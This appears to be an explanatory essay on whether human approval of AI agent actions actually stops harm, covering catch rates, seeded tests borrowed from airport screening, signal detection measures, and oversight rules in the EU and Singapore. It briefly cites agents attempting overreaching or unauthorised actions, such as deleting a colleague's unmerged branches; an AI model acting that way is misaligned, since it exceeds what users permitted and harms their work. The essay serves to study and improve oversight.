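A company can improve its plans and approval requests without knowing whether reviewers now stop more harmful actions. A named reviewer and a log of approvals show that oversight exists on paper, but it changes outcomes only if the reviewer's refusals prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. This resembles the difference between perceived and effective oversight, except that a whole organisation can be mistaken about it.

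### Measures that look good when review is poor

The usual measures are the approval rate, the time per decision, the number of refusals and the number of incidents. Suppose two reviewers each answer 1,000 requests in a month, and 20 of each reviewer's requests are for harmful actions:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Average time per request | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
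| Refusals | 30 | 30 |
| Incidents reported | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful actions refused | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Reviewer A has a catch rate of 15% and Reviewer B has one of 90%, but you can't tell this from the first four rows. Both approve 97% of requests, which looks about right because a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. Reviewer A takes longer on each request, which may reflect more care or just time spent reading email between requests. In Yan's experiment, the group that spent longer on each request blocked slightly less overreach. Of Reviewer A's 30 refusals, 27 stopped acceptable actions, although the total alone could look like active scrutiny.

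The clean incident record is partly luck. Reviewer A let 17 harmful actions through. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of causing damage that somebody reported within the month, there was still a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of a month with no reported incidents.

Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers speed up while their approval rate stays the same, whether they spend no longer on complex work, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These are warning signs, but experience can also make reviewers faster. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company counts refusals can refuse a few harmless requests every day.

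### Planting known errors

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly: the company mixes known bad items into real work and records how many the reviewer stops. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was one such test, with one bad item per session. In the branch cleanup, the software could occasionally replace a harmless request with one to delete a colleague's unmerged work. If the user approved it, the software would delete nothing and record a miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

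Airports have used seeded tests for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to introduce threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other dangerous items into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. The system records whether the screener responds.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported a suspicious item, the system immediately showed whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspected the bag again without the image.

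The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. In 1,184 of these tests, screeners found the item 79% of the time. Screeners who scored higher on planted images were also better at finding real items, with the odds almost 50% higher for each standard deviation (a typical difference between screeners) in score. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. A screener who catches 90% of planted images may therefore find fewer than 90% of real threats, though the score can still help to compare screeners or track changes over time.

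A screener had to see about 100 planted images in six months for the score to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider this enough to compare groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images. The number of images needed rose over the four years as most screeners' scores approached the maximum and became harder to tell apart.

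### What seeded tests get wrong

Planting test items raises the base rate of problems for reviewers to find. Airports do this partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. But the score then measures how people perform while the tests are running, and they might do worse without them.

With agents, the tests could also lead reviewers to take dangerous requests less seriously. If one in every 1,000 real requests is harmful and the software adds 20 harmful test requests for every 1,000 real ones, about 95% of the harmful requests a reviewer sees are tests. In a related problem at airports, a screener who learns that a suspicious item wasn't planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

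Reviewers may also recognise the test items. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. The airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures each, so screeners may have learned to recognise some of them, which could explain part of the rise in scores. A planted command is easy to spot if it has nothing to do with the agent's task. Past incidents would be a better source of test commands, provided someone adapts them to that task.

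The effect on trust is harder to estimate, and Buser and colleagues did not study it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their test scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for tests instead of threats. Reviewers who feel their employer is trying to trick them may also cooperate less. A company could reduce this risk by announcing that tests take place, revealing each one afterwards, and using the results to improve the requests before blaming reviewers.

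Seeded tests also cover only part of the job. Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep their covert tests, which can include bag searches and pat-downs. Similarly, a planted approval request doesn't test whether people read plans properly or whether the stop button works.

### Seeing the difference or just refusing more

A reviewer can raise their catch rate by refusing more actions overall. To detect this, a test must also measure how often the reviewer refuses acceptable actions. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure this because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

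Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each request makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, that harmful requests are more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer refuses any request above a certain threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and acceptable requests, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the catch rate and F is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(15%) is −1.04 and z(2%) is −2.05. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells harmful requests from acceptable ones, and a d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to refuse.

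The table shows an invented reviewer who answers 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, before and after two possible changes:

| | Harmful requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 15 (15%) | 198 (2%) | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| After a warning to be stricter | 30 (30%) | 594 (6%) | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| After clearer requests | 30 (30%) | 50 (0.5%) | 2.05 | 1.55 |

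Both changes double the catch rate. The warning makes the reviewer refuse more actions but leaves d′ almost unchanged, while the clearer requests help the reviewer see which actions are harmful. The warning stops 15 more harmful actions and 396 more acceptable ones, so it is still worthwhile if one harmful action does more harm than about 26 wrong refusals.

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to people who check the work of AI systems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI advice should report d′ and c, because accuracy can stay the same while people change how much evidence they require. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the theory to score job candidates on checking tasks. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more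 accurate than the person, so a stricter reviewer isn't always better. (That paper treats acceptance as the positive response, which reverses the sign of c.)

In the test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked about 30% of unauthorised actions and 32% of acceptable ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. The people in Yan's study who answered every request blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions and about 6% of necessary ones, a d′ of about 1.8. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, but without knowing how often they refused wrongly, we can't tell whether they failed to see the danger or were reluctant to say no.

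A low d′ may be due to missing information rather than the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the signs of a problem are available and whether the person can notice them. One way to test for missing information is to show reviewers the same planted actions with and without the missing facts. If d′ rises when the request lists the six unmerged branches, the low score was partly due to what the original request left out.

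### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose a company wants to know whether a reviewer catches 15% or 30% of harmful requests. With 20 planted requests, the expected number of catches is 3 or 6, and chance can easily hide the difference. The table shows how often the company would reach the wrong conclusion if it chose a sensible cut-off:

| Planted requests | Catches needed to count as 30% | Error if the true rate is 15% | Error if the true rate is 30% |
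|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 17% | 24% |
| 50 | 11 | 12% | 8% |
| 100 | 22 | 4% | 3% |

Fifty planted requests are enough for a reasonable indication of whether human review works, and 100 are enough for a fairly reliable one. At two per working day, planting 100 would take ten weeks, and the reviewer's habits might change in that time.

Testing a whole team is often more practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30% after a software change, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 120 planted requests before the change and 120 after it. A team of 60 could reach that number if each person received two in each period. The result would show whether the change helped the team, but would reveal very little about any one reviewer.

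### What the rules ask for

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces. Overseers who are aware of this tendency may still over-rely on the system, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

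These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards could still include methods for testing oversight. An agent that only tidies a code repository would usually not count as high-risk.

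The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more specific about agents. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and for others that the user chooses. It also recommends regular audits of an organisation's oversight. The suggested indicators are how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ greatly from the rest. IMDA presents low override rates and short response times only as possible signs of trouble. But Reviewer A would pass all of these checks, and the framework doesn't recommend measuring a catch rate.

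The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, includes a companion report on agents. The report finds that the major platforms now offer more than yes-or-no approval. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that the person can change its details. The report also says that approval fatigue is already straining action-by-action approval. It recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but doesn't set a similar test of the reviewer's reliability. None of the three documents requires measuring reviewers' catch rate.

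### Whether requiring review can do harm

Review that doesn't work may be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. They concern decisions such as whether a judge follows a risk score when deciding to release a defendant. Green's argument runs as follows:

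1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them.
3. The condition therefore provides little protection, but makes faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

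The second step is the most open to dispute. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. In some tasks, for example, people decided more accurately when they chose from a short list of options proposed by the system. Green's evidence also comes from algorithms that advise people, while agents act for themselves. But the low catch rates for approval requests suggest that the argument applies at least as strongly to agents. The Tempe crash is a partial parallel to the fourth step, because investigators ranked the operator's distraction above Uber's failings.

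Green proposes requiring evidence that human oversight works, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide this evidence for the oversight it plans. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only after approval. For an agent, a seeded test could supply part of the evidence.

One reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching errors, and that these don't depend on a high catch rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. This makes it possible to hold somebody responsible. Review also lets people contest a decision. Someone whose benefits have been stopped, or whose branch has disappeared, can complain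 to a person with the power to put it right.

This is a good reason to name a responsible person and give people a way to appeal, but it doesn't justify every approval button. A user who approves the two-hundredth request of the day without understanding it doesn't meet the tracing condition, even though their name is in the log. The person who decided what the agent may do without asking often meets the condition better. An appeal also comes after the decision, so it can correct a wrongly refused benefit but can't restore deleted work that was unmerged and that nobody else had saved.
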